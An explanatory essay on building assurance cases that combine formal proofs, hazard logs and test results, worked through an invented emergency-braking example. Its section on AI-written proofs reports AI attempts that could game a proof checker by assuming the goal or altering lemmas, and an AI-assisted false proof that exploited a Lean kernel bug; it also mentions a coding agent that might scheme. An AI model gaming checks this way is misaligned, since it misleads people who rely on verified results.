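# Combining formal proofs, hazard logs and test results in one assurance argument

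## Assurance arguments and the three kinds of evidence

An assurance argument is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has a stated property. The property is usually safety, but engineers also write such arguments for security and general dependability. The argument and its evidence together make an assurance case, which is called a safety case when the property is safety. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021) defines an assurance case as applying to a particular use in a particular environment, so a case for a braking system on dry city streets does not show that the system is safe on ice.

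Most assurance cases draw on different kinds of evidence, such as a proof about a program, a hazard log listing what could go wrong, and a set of test results. There is no obvious way to combine these, and much of the literature on assurance is about how to do so.

The older way to assure a system is to follow a standard. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, uses the example of DO-178C, the guidelines for airliner software. They set 71 objectives for the most critical programs but give no explicit reason why meeting all 71 should make a program fit to fly, though the committee presumably had reasons. An assurance case requires the developer to write the reasons down but leaves the developer free to choose the evidence, which helps when the system or technique is too new for the standard.

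The practice developed in British heavy industry. The nuclear industry wrote safety cases as narratives from the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957. In the late 1970s the UK was considering an American reactor design that relied more on computers, even for emergency shutdown. The engineers found no good way to account for computers in a narrative, so they demanded an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Within a decade its reportable accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75 per cent, though it is unclear from that figure how much of the fall was due to safety cases.

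The company that builds or runs the system normally writes the case. A government committee under Lord Robens set out the principle behind this in 1972, that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it. Independent assessors then examine the case, and a regulator or certification authority decides whether to accept it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that setting an argument out clearly does not make it true, and leaves readers to decide whether the support is adequate.

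Readers can misjudge a safety case. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, recalls the Nimrod aircraft that Britain lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the Nimrod's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and found that it had missed the key dangers. Rushby worries most that a custom-made case may have no readers beyond its developers and one regulator, and that people who expect a system to be safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

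### How claims, inferences and evidence fit together

A claim is a true-or-false statement that needs support, such as "The pump is adequately safe for routine use", rather than a topic such as "pump safety". Subclaims support the claim, and further subclaims support those, until the author reaches statements that evidence can support directly. Each link is an inference, and a careful author states why it holds.

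Hawkins works through a small case for an insulin infusion pump. The top claim is the one just quoted. A design document specifies which pump he means, the user's guide defines what counts as routine, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. He takes the hazards one at a time. The pump's hazard log lists three: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection from the pump. He argues that the pump is adequately safe because these are its credible hazards and the makers have reduced the risk of each as far as is reasonably practicable. Each of the three subclaims about risk reduction still needs its own support.

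If nobody thought of a fourth hazard, all three subclaims can be true while the top claim is false. Logicians call an inference deductive when true premises guarantee the conclusion, and inductive when they only make it likely. Most safety arguments contain at least one inductive step.

Rushby points out that showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe. Other inferences from parts to whole are sound. For example, a system whose three subsystems take 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds meets a 10-millisecond limit, given some assumptions about whatever connects them. Rushby wants every inference from claim to claim to be deductive, with all the uncertainty kept at the bottom of the argument, where evidence supports claims. He calls this a radical proposal and leaves open whether it is feasible in practice.

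Engineers usually draw these arguments as diagrams, in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. In GSN, a rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds the strategy that connects a goal to its subgoals, and a circle holds a reference to an item of evidence, called a solution. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the safety consultancy Adelard, has much the same parts under plainer names. Its arrows point the other way, and CAE authors tend to write more about why each step holds, while GSN authors rely more on the diagram's structure. Rushby faults both notations for leaving some of their meaning undefined. GSN authors may even omit the strategy between a goal and its subgoals, so two readers can infer different ones without noticing.

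The example diagram in the GSN standard, which Rushby reproduces, combines a proof with hazard analysis. Its top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. One branch has a goal for each hazard: H1 no longer exists, H2 has a probability below one in a million per year, and H3 has a probability below one in a thousand per year. A formal verification and a fault tree analysis support these goals. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The diagram also includes an oval containing the assumption that the list of hazards is complete. Nothing in the diagram supports this assumption, and GSN does not require any support for it.

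### What a proof, a hazard log and a test report contain

A formal proof shows that a mathematical model of a system or program meets a formal specification, which is a precise statement of required behaviour. The proof files contain the model, the specification, some assumptions about the surroundings (such as how quickly the brakes respond) and a chain of logical steps that a proof-checking program has accepted. The result holds for every case the model allows, which for most programs is more than anyone could test.

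A formal proof is a result about the model and the specification. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, discuss what might persuade an assessor that a piece of software has no critical faults. They list a formal proof, but also high confidence that the specification captures the properties that matter and a record of tests without failures.

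A hazard log is the maintained record of identified hazards, their causes, severity, mitigations and status. It covers accidents that could conceivably happen as well as those that have. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure for military projects, each entry includes a reference number, a description of the hazard, the severity of the accident it could cause, and target and predicted probabilities. It also records what the engineers did to reduce the risk, or why they did nothing. Nobody deletes an entry. If a hazard turns out not to matter, the administrator closes it, marks it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and records the justification, which an auditor can later dispute.

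The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Hazard Log Template* is shorter, a single table with columns for the hazard, its consequence, the existing mitigations, the current risk, further mitigations, the revised risk, and who must act by when. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP05. Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2021) distinguishes the two activities that fill either kind of log. Identification produces the list of hazards, and analysis is the detailed study of those on the list, so it does not cover any hazard that identification missed.

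A test report contains the test cases, how the testers chose them, the test conditions and the results. It should also describe the test oracle, which decides whether the outcome of a test was correct. The oracle can be another program, a measuring instrument or a person with a checklist, and a faulty oracle can pass a faulty system. Rushby reprints part of a case study about a shutdown system. The case study gives separate arguments that the oracle works, that the test harness runs the tests and reports the results correctly, and that the test cases are realistic.

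What a clean test result means depends on how the testers chose their cases. In coverage testing, they choose cases that together exercise the program to some stated degree. One demanding measure, common in aviation, is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition inside a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. In statistical testing, they draw cases at random from the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation arises in real use. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous assurance cases, states that such tests can justify a claim about the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails the next time it has to act.

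Coverage testing cannot justify that claim, because test cases that exercise every part of a program reveal little about how often each part runs in use. It can support other claims. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a program that has passed tests with MC/DC coverage and no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the measured claim, because it states what the evidence is. An argument is needed to get from there to the useful claim, which states what the evidence means, in this case that the program contains no unreachable code, such as old debugging routines that a fault might activate. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) notes that this step might require testers to measure coverage on the executable code rather than the source code.

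The distinction between measured and useful claims also applies to proofs. "The checker accepted the proof" is a measured claim, while "the car will stop in time" is a useful one. Some engineers put the reasons for trusting the step from one to the other in a separate confidence argument, to keep the argument about hazards uncluttered.

### Uncertainty and confidence

Littlewood and Rushby use a coin to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, however much they study it. This is "uncertainty in the world", or aleatory uncertainty. If the coin may be biased, we are also unsure of the probability of heads, though we become less unsure with more tosses. They call this "uncertainty about the world", or epistemic uncertainty.

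For a safety system, the probability of failure on demand corresponds to the coin's chance of heads. The computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than one in a thousand. Evidence can reduce uncertainty about whether the true figure is one in a thousand or one in fifty, but even someone who knew the true figure could not tell whether the system would fail on the next demand.

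Sizewell B also has a hard-wired backup, simple enough that its engineers might have claimed it contains no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call this property "perfection", meaning that the system will never fail in operation, except through hardware wearing out. An assessor who finds the claim plausible but not certain can express that confidence as a probability of perfection.

Confidence in a claim is also a probability, the one an assessor assigns to the claim being true. Doubt is one minus confidence, so confidence of 0.95 leaves doubt of 0.05. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that these numbers are subjective judgements, not measured frequencies, and that several assessors should preferably agree on them. A single sentence can therefore contain two kinds of probability. In "I am 95 per cent confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand", one in a thousand is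 a limit on the system's failure rate, and 95 per cent is the speaker's confidence that the system meets it.

Engineers disagree about whether to put numbers on such beliefs. Bloomfield and Rushby favour doing so, and cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which people interpreted "fair chance" differently. They also cite the best example for the other side, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had serious worries beforehand about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too reassuring.

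*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies the same framework to AI, covering both a coding agent that might scheme and a superintelligence that does not yet exist. The argument is easier to build for the coding agent because its routes to harm are easier to list.

### An invented example: a car that brakes for pedestrians

The following example is invented, and its figures do not come from any manufacturer. A car's emergency-braking system has two parts, a detector and a controller. The detector monitors the road and reports any pedestrian ahead, with the distance. It is a learned component, which means that engineers used machine learning to fit its behaviour to data instead of writing the rules themselves. The controller, a conventional program of modest size, receives the report and applies the brakes. The engineers have a proof,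 a hazard log and a test report.

The proof concerns the controller. It establishes that a car travelling at 50 km/h will stop before it reaches the pedestrian, if the detector reports the pedestrian at a distance of 25 m or more. It assumes a delay of 0.5 s before the brakes take hold and a deceleration of at least 6 m/s² from then on. The arithmetic underneath is short. A speed of 50 km/h is 13.9 m/s, so the car covers 6.9 m during the delay. Braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, here 16.1 m. The total is

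6.9 m + 16.1 m = 23.0 m,

which leaves 2 m to spare.

The hazard log has three entries:

- **H1, missed or late detection.** The detector does not report a pedestrian, or does so when the pedestrian is already nearer than 25 m.
- **H2, wet road.** If the tyres can manage only 4 m/s², the car needs 31.1 m to stop. With a report at exactly 25 m, it would still be moving at about 25 km/h when it reached the pedestrian.
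- **H3, braking without cause.** The car brakes hard for a pedestrian who is not there, and the vehicle behind runs into it.

The test report concerns the detector. Engineers put it through 4,602 encounters with pedestrians, and it did not miss one or report one late.

The proof that the controller stops the car starts from a report that only the detector can supply, and the proof's assumption about deceleration fails on the wet road in H2. It is therefore not enough to join the documents in sequence, with the tests showing that the detector sees the pedestrian in time, the proof showing that the controller stops the car, and the log covering whatever else might go wrong. What do the proof, the hazard log and the 4,602 encounters together justify believing about the car?

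## What a proof, a hazard log and a test campaign each establish

The proof about the car's controller covers every case the model allows, so it looks like the strongest of the engineers' documents. But it also depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has proved.

### Proofs

The proof establishes that the car stops in time if the controller behaves like the model, the speed and brakes are as the engineers assumed, and the detector correctly reports the pedestrian at 25 m or more. It provides no evidence that these conditions hold for a real car on a real street.

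Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, lists the ways a verification can mislead an assessor, which he calls hazards to verification. The car's hazard log would not include them because they are threats to the assurance argument rather than to the pedestrian.

The requirements behind a proof may be wrong. Engineers might prove that the car stops within 25 m even though pedestrians on that street tend to step out at 15 m. Rushby thinks that building software to the wrong requirements is the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, but he leaves it out of his ranking because he has in mind small, simple software, a monitor or a backup, whose requirements come straight from the safety case. If those requirements are wrong, so is the safety case, and the certification of the whole system is in doubt. This seems a fair reason not to blame the proof, but it does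 not help an assessor who has to decide about the car.

Engineers who have the right requirement can still formalize it wrongly. Sometimes their formal statements contradict each other, and a prover can derive anything from a contradiction, including that the car stops. They can rule out contradictions by exhibiting a model, a structure in which all the statements are true. It is harder to catch a consistent specification that does not mean what its author intended. Rushby recalls that when people first ran mechanical analysis on a number of specifications in the formal notation Z, some of industrial significance, they found flaws in most of them.

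His remedy is to check the specification by trying to prove theorems that should follow from it and others that should not. The car's engineers could use the prover to try to prove that the car also stops when the detector first reports the pedestrian at 5 m. If the prover finds a proof, something is wrong with the specification.

The verification may also fail to cover the whole system. Engineers often verify an algorithm or a design model and then translate it by hand into executable code. A square root that is exact in the model has finite precision on the computer. When engineers use several tools, the tools may interpret the same specification differently or leave part of the system unanalysed. Rushby therefore wants thorough testing of the running system even after a comprehensive proof. He suggests generating the tests from the most detailed formal specification, which also serves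 as the test oracle.

Finally, the prover may be unsound, meaning it can accept a proof of something false. Provers are complicated programs, often more so than the programs they verify. Many designers therefore pass every proof step through a small kernel that applies a few basic rules. The kernel of one prover, HOL Light, has about 400 lines of code, and a strengthened version of HOL Light has proved the kernel sound. The strengthening was necessary because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sound prover cannot prove its own soundness.

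From personal experience, Rushby ranks wrong formalization as the greatest concern, then incomplete coverage, with an unsound prover a distant third. Even a flawless proof that covers the whole system can establish something other than what the engineers believe it does. All the major provers have had flaws, but he knew of no false result that had been used in a larger context. He also admits that other people had found mistakes in his own specifications, though none that invalidated his theorems. Lawrence Paulson, who created the prover Isabelle, described a similar experience in a mailing-list thread with Schmalz and others. He wrote that he had never seen soundness bugs spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties.

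Rushby also puts numbers on the ranking. For simple backup software, he believes careful work could persuade an assessor to put the probability of a wrong formal statement at about 1 in 10,000. He suggests a similar figure for gaps in coverage, and 1 in 100,000 or less for an unsound prover. These are his judgements of what an assessor could reasonably believe, and he does not derive them from data.

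### Defects in verified software

If the ranking is right, most defects in verified software should come from bad formalization, fewer from gaps in coverage, and hardly any from the proof checker.

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program does what the source code prescribes. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the compiler's known bugs and finds none in the verified parts. Two were in the front end, in corner cases that real programs should rarely reach, and a few were subtle semantic errors in the back ends, which generate code for particular processors. Most were in the last step, which expands and prints the assembly instructions and which the compiler's developers had trusted without verifying.

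*Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined aws-c-common, a C library that Amazon Web Services had verified, and found several non-trivial errors in the specifications. The engineers had replaced some functions with stubs, simplified stand-ins that keep a verification manageable, and one faulty stub hid a specification error. A search for vacuous checks, which pass only because the situation they describe can never arise, found more errors. Some errors had survived for years, although earlier work on the library had recommended code review and coverage measurements as safeguards for the specifications.

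The most recent case is lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression software. Ten AI agents built it in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. They proved, among other things, that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that in April 2026 another AI agent fuzzed the program, running it on huge numbers of mutated inputs. After 105 million runs in about 19 hours, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it had found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code every Lean program relies on. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the part of lean-zip that reads archives, which nobody had proved anything about.

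None of these defects came from a faulty proof checker, so Rushby seems right to have ranked that last. The order of the other two is less clear. AWS's library fits his view that formalization is the main problem, while CompCert and lean-zip point more to incomplete coverage. But gaps in coverage may be easier to notice. A fuzzer can find a crash in unverified code, but a program that meets a wrong specification passes every check derived from it, so somebody has to reread the specification to find the mistake.

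Trying to prove a system correct also finds defects before the system goes into use. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that the engineers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 during testing and 144 during verification. It would help to know how thorough the testing was, but a proof attempt clearly finds many bugs that ordinary testing misses.

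### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, few engineers could obtain proofs of this kind. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) collects earlier tests in which automatic systems proved between 12 and 48 per cent of the theorems they attempted. Kan and colleagues gave whole lemmas to a general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7. The agent wrote a proof, the checker returned any error, and the agent tried again, up to thirty times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. An expert can take days to prove one such lemma. The agent also proved all 217 lemmas about the safety of standard libraries for the Rust programming language.

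Automatic checks rejected any of the agent's attempts that left a gap, assumed the goal as an axiom, or dropped or altered a target lemma. These checks matter because human experts had already decided what was worth proving and written the lemmas, so the agent only had to find proofs.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 existing open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the researchers turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. The proof covers every input up to 64 MB, not just the many that a fuzz test tries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzzing had missed.

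Proofs that take little effort help most with incomplete coverage, because engineers can now verify parts of a system that they used to leave alone. When a proof is about compiled code, the compiler can't introduce a fault afterwards. The properties proved are still narrow, though. For example, a library that handles memory safely on every input can still return the wrong answer each time.

Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with wrong formalization. It makes Rushby's challenges easier to run, since an engineer can give an agent dozens of test theorems in an afternoon, but someone still has to think of what ought to follow from the formalization. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in this work being hard, but researchers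 with nothing to sell describe the same division of labour in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which concerns a method for learning a simple machine's behaviour by asking questions about it. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to add the main correctness theorems and some of the proofs, and they write that the human reviewer's remaining task was to check that the theorem statements express the intended properties.

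Software can now generate specifications too. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a prover that has nearly saturated the current benchmarks for verifying code. To get harder problems, its developers automatically generated new ones, along with their specifications, from programming competitions. They note that this works only if the specifications capture the intended behaviour.

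Proving theorems faster with AI does not correct wrong requirements. If pedestrians step out at 15 m, the car will still hit them, however quickly an AI proves the 25 m theorem.

AI has made unsound provers a greater concern. The CompCert review argues that nobody is likely to stumble on a bug in a proof checker by accident, fail to notice, and believe a false theorem. But an AI system that makes thousands of attempts, and counts as successful whenever the checker accepts one, may well find such a bug. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted the proof, which was worthless because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account that an older version of nanoda, an independent checker, had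 also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that a malicious program could have used the kernel bug to prove any theorem. Six days earlier, the developers had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

The developers fixed Kumar's bug quickly, and nobody seems to have relied on the false theorem. They have since added four more kernels so that users can check a proof with all of them, as de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude wrote one of these kernels and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in that kernel, but bugs in the compiler or runtime could still make it accept a false theorem. The developers therefore also had AI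 translate the kernel into Rust, reasoning that the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers.

Anyone who receives an AI-written proof should probably run it through several up-to-date checkers and then read the theorem statement slowly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives similar advice about mathematics. The Lean code behind AI-written papers is important evidence, but readers need to test it first, and in many cases nobody has yet done so systematically.

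### Hazard logs

People build a hazard log by studying a design and asking what could go wrong. The log directly supports only the claim that these people, using this method, identified these hazards and dealt with them in these ways. But it also determines which claims the assurance argument has to support.

The argument template in *Software Safety Arguments*, by Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, starts from the goal that a system is acceptably safe to operate. The next goal is that all *identified* hazards occur at acceptably low rates, and the argument then branches to cover those hazards. For each hazard to which software contributes, the engineers can argue that it is absent, that its probability is low enough, or that the system detects and handles it. The evidence they need depends on which of these they argue. If the hazard is a late output, they might analyse the code and its scheduling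 to show that it is absent, test the system to show that its probability is low, or show that a watchdog timer catches it.

A hazard that nobody identified has no branch in the argument, so nobody looks for evidence about it and the argument appears complete. Suppose the car brakes hard for a real pedestrian, stops in time, and a lorry runs into it from behind. H3 in the log covers only braking without cause. The event satisfies the proved property because the car stopped before it reached the pedestrian. It also passes the tests because the detector reported the pedestrian in time, so more proofs and tests of the same kind would not reveal the hazard.

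Weaver and colleagues therefore add a separate goal of showing that the safety requirements are valid, including that they cover every hazard the software can contribute to. This is better than the GSN standard's example diagram, which assumes that the hazard list is complete. But the evidence they propose would show only that the hazard analysis was thorough. A thorough analysis can still miss a hazard, and it is hard to know how often that happens.

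Weaver and colleagues sort software failures into outputs that are missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. Going through these types for each component can help engineers find gaps in the hazard log. For the car's detector, H1 covers missing and late reports and H3 covers unwanted ones. A report with the wrong distance has no entry of its own, although the proof relies on the distance being right.

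The assumptions of a proof are another good source of hazard log entries, since each is a condition that might fail. H2 covers the assumption about deceleration, but no entry covers the one about speed. At 60 km/h the car needs 31.5 m to stop, so after a report at 25 m it would reach the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. The lorry is harder to find this way because it does not correspond to any assumption in the proof.

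Comparing the hazards found by two teams gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards in a system, another finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the hazards, there are 15/0.6 = 25 in total. The teams have listed 23 different hazards between them, so about 2 are missing from both lists.

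The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same things, which is likely when they have the same training and read the same accident reports. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes evidence for this from programming. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, separate teams wrote programs to the same requirements. Each program was very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict. Finding hazards is a different task from programming, so this is only suggestive. Still, an assessor should not take agreement between two similar teams as strong evidence that the log is complete.

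### Test campaigns

The engineers tested the detector in 4,602 encounters with pedestrians and saw no failures. They chose this number because it is the smallest that gives 99 per cent confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, given a particular starting belief.

Let *p* be the probability that the detector misses a pedestrian, or reports one late, in any one encounter. Before the tests, the engineers treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If the encounters are independent, the probability of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the engineers should now weight each value of *p* by that probability. The area under the curve (1 − *p*)ⁿ between 0 and 1 is 1/(*n* + 1), so they multiply by *n* + 1 to make the total probability equal 1. Their new belief about *p* then has the density

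(*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Their remaining doubt that *p* is below 0.001 is the area under this curve to the right of 0.001, which is 0.999ⁿ⁺¹. For 99 per cent confidence, the doubt must be no more than 0.01:

0.999ⁿ⁺¹ ≤ 0.01, so *n* + 1 ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9.

Since *n* is a whole number, *n* + 1 must be at least 4,603, so *n* must be at least 4,602. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from IEC 61508, an international safety standard, that gives rounded figures of 4,600 demands for 99 per cent confidence and 3,000 for 95 per cent.

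The uniform prior has little effect on the number. Without a prior, the calculation gives 4,603, the number of successes in a row that a detector with *p* of exactly 0.001 would have a 1-in-100 chance of achieving. The prior matters more for predictions. On the same assumptions, there is only an even chance that the next 4,602 encounters will also pass without a failure, partly because a uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility that a system never fails.

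A single failure in the 4,602 encounters would have lowered confidence that *p* is below 0.001 to about 94 per cent. If the engineers then fixed the fault, they would have a different detector, so they would normally have to start the tests again.

Even the clean result is not very reassuring for a car, because a fleet that has a million such encounters a year could fail in almost a thousand of them and still satisfy the claim.

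The calculation assumes that the probability of failure is the same in every encounter, that the test encounters match the operational profile, and that the oracle is right. Daniels and Tudor think the first assumption is unwarranted for most software. They describe a program that passes 65,535 tests in a row and fails the next because a counter overflows. Another program mishandles 29 February, so if it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then breaks on the first leap day. They also cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a small change in operational profile from Ariane 4 had catastrophic effects on the software.

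Defenders of statistical testing, such as Ladkin and Littlewood, agree that a program which fails on some input will always fail when exactly the same circumstances recur, but they reply that those circumstances arise at random. This seems right. Testers who drew their dates from the whole period of intended use would not be misled by the leap-year program, so the example shows a bad sample rather than a bad formula. But testers often do not know which features of the environment matter, so they cannot be sure their sample is good. Standards bodies also disagree. IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, whereas DO-178C, the airliner guidelines, gives no guidance on predicting software failure rates because the available methods did not inspire enough confidence.

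Even if every assumption holds, testing cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as some systems need. Rushby explains the aviation figure using a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10 million flight hours. If each of ten subsystems has ten possible catastrophic failures, and none should be expected in the life of the fleet, each failure can have a probability of only about one in a billion per hour.

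If a system runs continuously for *t* hours without a failure, the doubt that remains is roughly e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the failure rate the engineers want to rule out. With *r* at one in a billion per hour, 99 per cent confidence takes 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years. Rushby cites a calculation by Butler and Finelli that a suitable test campaign could require 114,000 years, or a billion hours. By this formula, that many hours without a failure would give only 63 per cent confidence. Running a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. Daniels and Tudor add that running a million copies for one hour each does not show that the software will run for two hours. Rushby puts the practical limit of such testing at a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000.

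Running several versions of a program and letting them vote can improve reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently. If three versions each failed once in a thousand demands, and did so independently, all three would fail together once in a billion demands, a million times less often than a single version. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the versions did not fail independently. Hatton later estimated from their data that voting among three versions improved reliability by a factor of 5 to 9, which is useful but far less than a million.

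Aviation has instead relied on evidence that the software is correct. Rushby notes that DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, set 65 objectives for software whose failure could be hazardous and added one more, MC/DC coverage, for software whose failure could be catastrophic. He asks how that addition could reduce the probability of failure from about 1 in 10 million per hour to 1 in a billion, when coverage testing does not measure failure rates.

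### The braking car

Only the tests give direct evidence about missed or late detection (H1). Neither the proof nor the tests show how the car would behave on a wet road (H2). Nothing supports a claim about braking without cause (H3), because all 4,602 encounters involved a pedestrian.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it depends on | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the controller | From 50 km/h, the modelled car stops in 23.0 m, so it does not reach a pedestrian reported at 25 m or more | A correct report, brakes that take hold within 0.5 s, deceleration of at least 6 m/s², and a running program that matches the model | A wrong specification, a fault in code outside the proof, a wet road, a speed of 60 km/h |
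| Hazard log | The engineers identified H1, H2 and H3, so the argument needs a claim about each | The engineers' method, experience and imagination | Any hazard without an entry, such as a lorry hitting the car after it has rightly braked |
| Test report on the detector | 99 per cent confidence that the detector misses or reports late in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters | A uniform prior, independent encounters that match real use, a reliable oracle, and an unchanged detector | Conditions absent from the tests, false alarms, faults in the controller or brakes |

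## Confidence arguments and assurance deficits

The braking car's proof, hazard log and test report all depend on conditions they do not establish. An assessor will ask why the engineers believe these conditions hold, so the engineers have to record their reasons.

Engineers have often left their reasons for confidence out of safety cases. Mayo, Weaver and Kelly (2006), in *Gaining Confidence in Goal-based Safety Cases*, observed that the certainty with which a safety case meets its requirements often remained implicit during certification. Engineers who did write their reasons down tended to mix them into the argument about hazards. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed separating the two in what they call an assured safety argument. It links a safety argument, which explains how the engineers have dealt with each hazard, to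 a confidence argument, which gives the reasons to believe the safety argument.

### Why they split the argument

Hawkins and colleagues complain that engineers put anything that might be relevant to safety into a single argument. Claims about brakes end up next to claims about staff training and document control, some included just in case. The argument grows until reviewers can't see its weak points, and engineers can leave out something necessary without noticing.

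They require everything in the safety argument to have a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard, and every claim to be about the system, its parts or their properties. "The car stops within 23.0 m" meets these requirements. "The test engineers were competent" is a claim about people, so it goes into the confidence argument.

The rule makes sense because test results can be misleading. The oracle may be faulty, the testers may depart from the procedure or test the wrong version, or someone may corrupt the results before the analysis. None of these would cause a car to hit a pedestrian, but any of them could give the engineers a false belief about whether the car will do so.

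### Where a confidence argument attaches

The two arguments meet at assurance claim points. In a GSN diagram, the author marks one with a small black rectangle on the link between two elements, because every link involves an assertion that somebody could doubt. There are three kinds of link:

- An inference connects a claim to its subclaims. In the car's argument, the engineers assert that dealing with H1, H2 and H3 is enough to make the car adequately safe.
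- A context link connects part of the argument to background information. The engineers assert that the hazard log is the right list of hazards for this car.
- An evidence link connects a claim to the evidence for it. The engineers assert that 4,602 clean encounters support the claim about the detector.

The confidence argument for a piece of context or evidence has to show that it is appropriate, meaning that it suits the claim, and trustworthy, meaning that there were no flaws in how people produced it. Hawkins and colleagues expect trustworthiness to be easier to argue. That seems right for the car, where it is much easier to show that nobody altered the test results than to show that the test streets resemble real ones.

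Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, suggest a way to find flaws in how people produced an item of evidence. They list its inputs, such as people, tools, a procedure and test cases, and apply a guideword to each. "Less" applied to people could mean that the testers are not competent enough. "Other than" applied to test cases could mean that an expected output is wrongly defined, so that the software passes a test without doing what it should.

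The idea has since entered the official guidance. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists confidence arguments among the changes to GSN. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) recommends separating arguments about risk, confidence and conformance with standards.

### From finding a deficit to accepting it

An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in a claim. Hawkins and colleagues compare it to a blind spot, because evidence that filled the gap could support or undermine the claim. Suppose engineers claim that a program always returns a value, but nobody has analysed the code for infinite loops. The engineers should ask how likely it is that such an analysis would find one.

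At each assurance claim point, the engineers give their reasons for the assertion and then list the deficits. They judge each deficit by how likely the assertion is to be false and how much damage that would do to the safety argument. They can reduce a deficit by changing the design, restricting how people use the system, changing the safety argument (for example, by adding an independent source of evidence), or gathering more evidence for the confidence argument.

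Some assurance deficits always remain, because engineers could always collect more evidence. The effort they spend on a deficit should reflect the risk it poses. To accept the remaining deficits, they argue that significant evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, or that the safety argument does not depend much on the assertion. The published argument pattern requires only one of these arguments.

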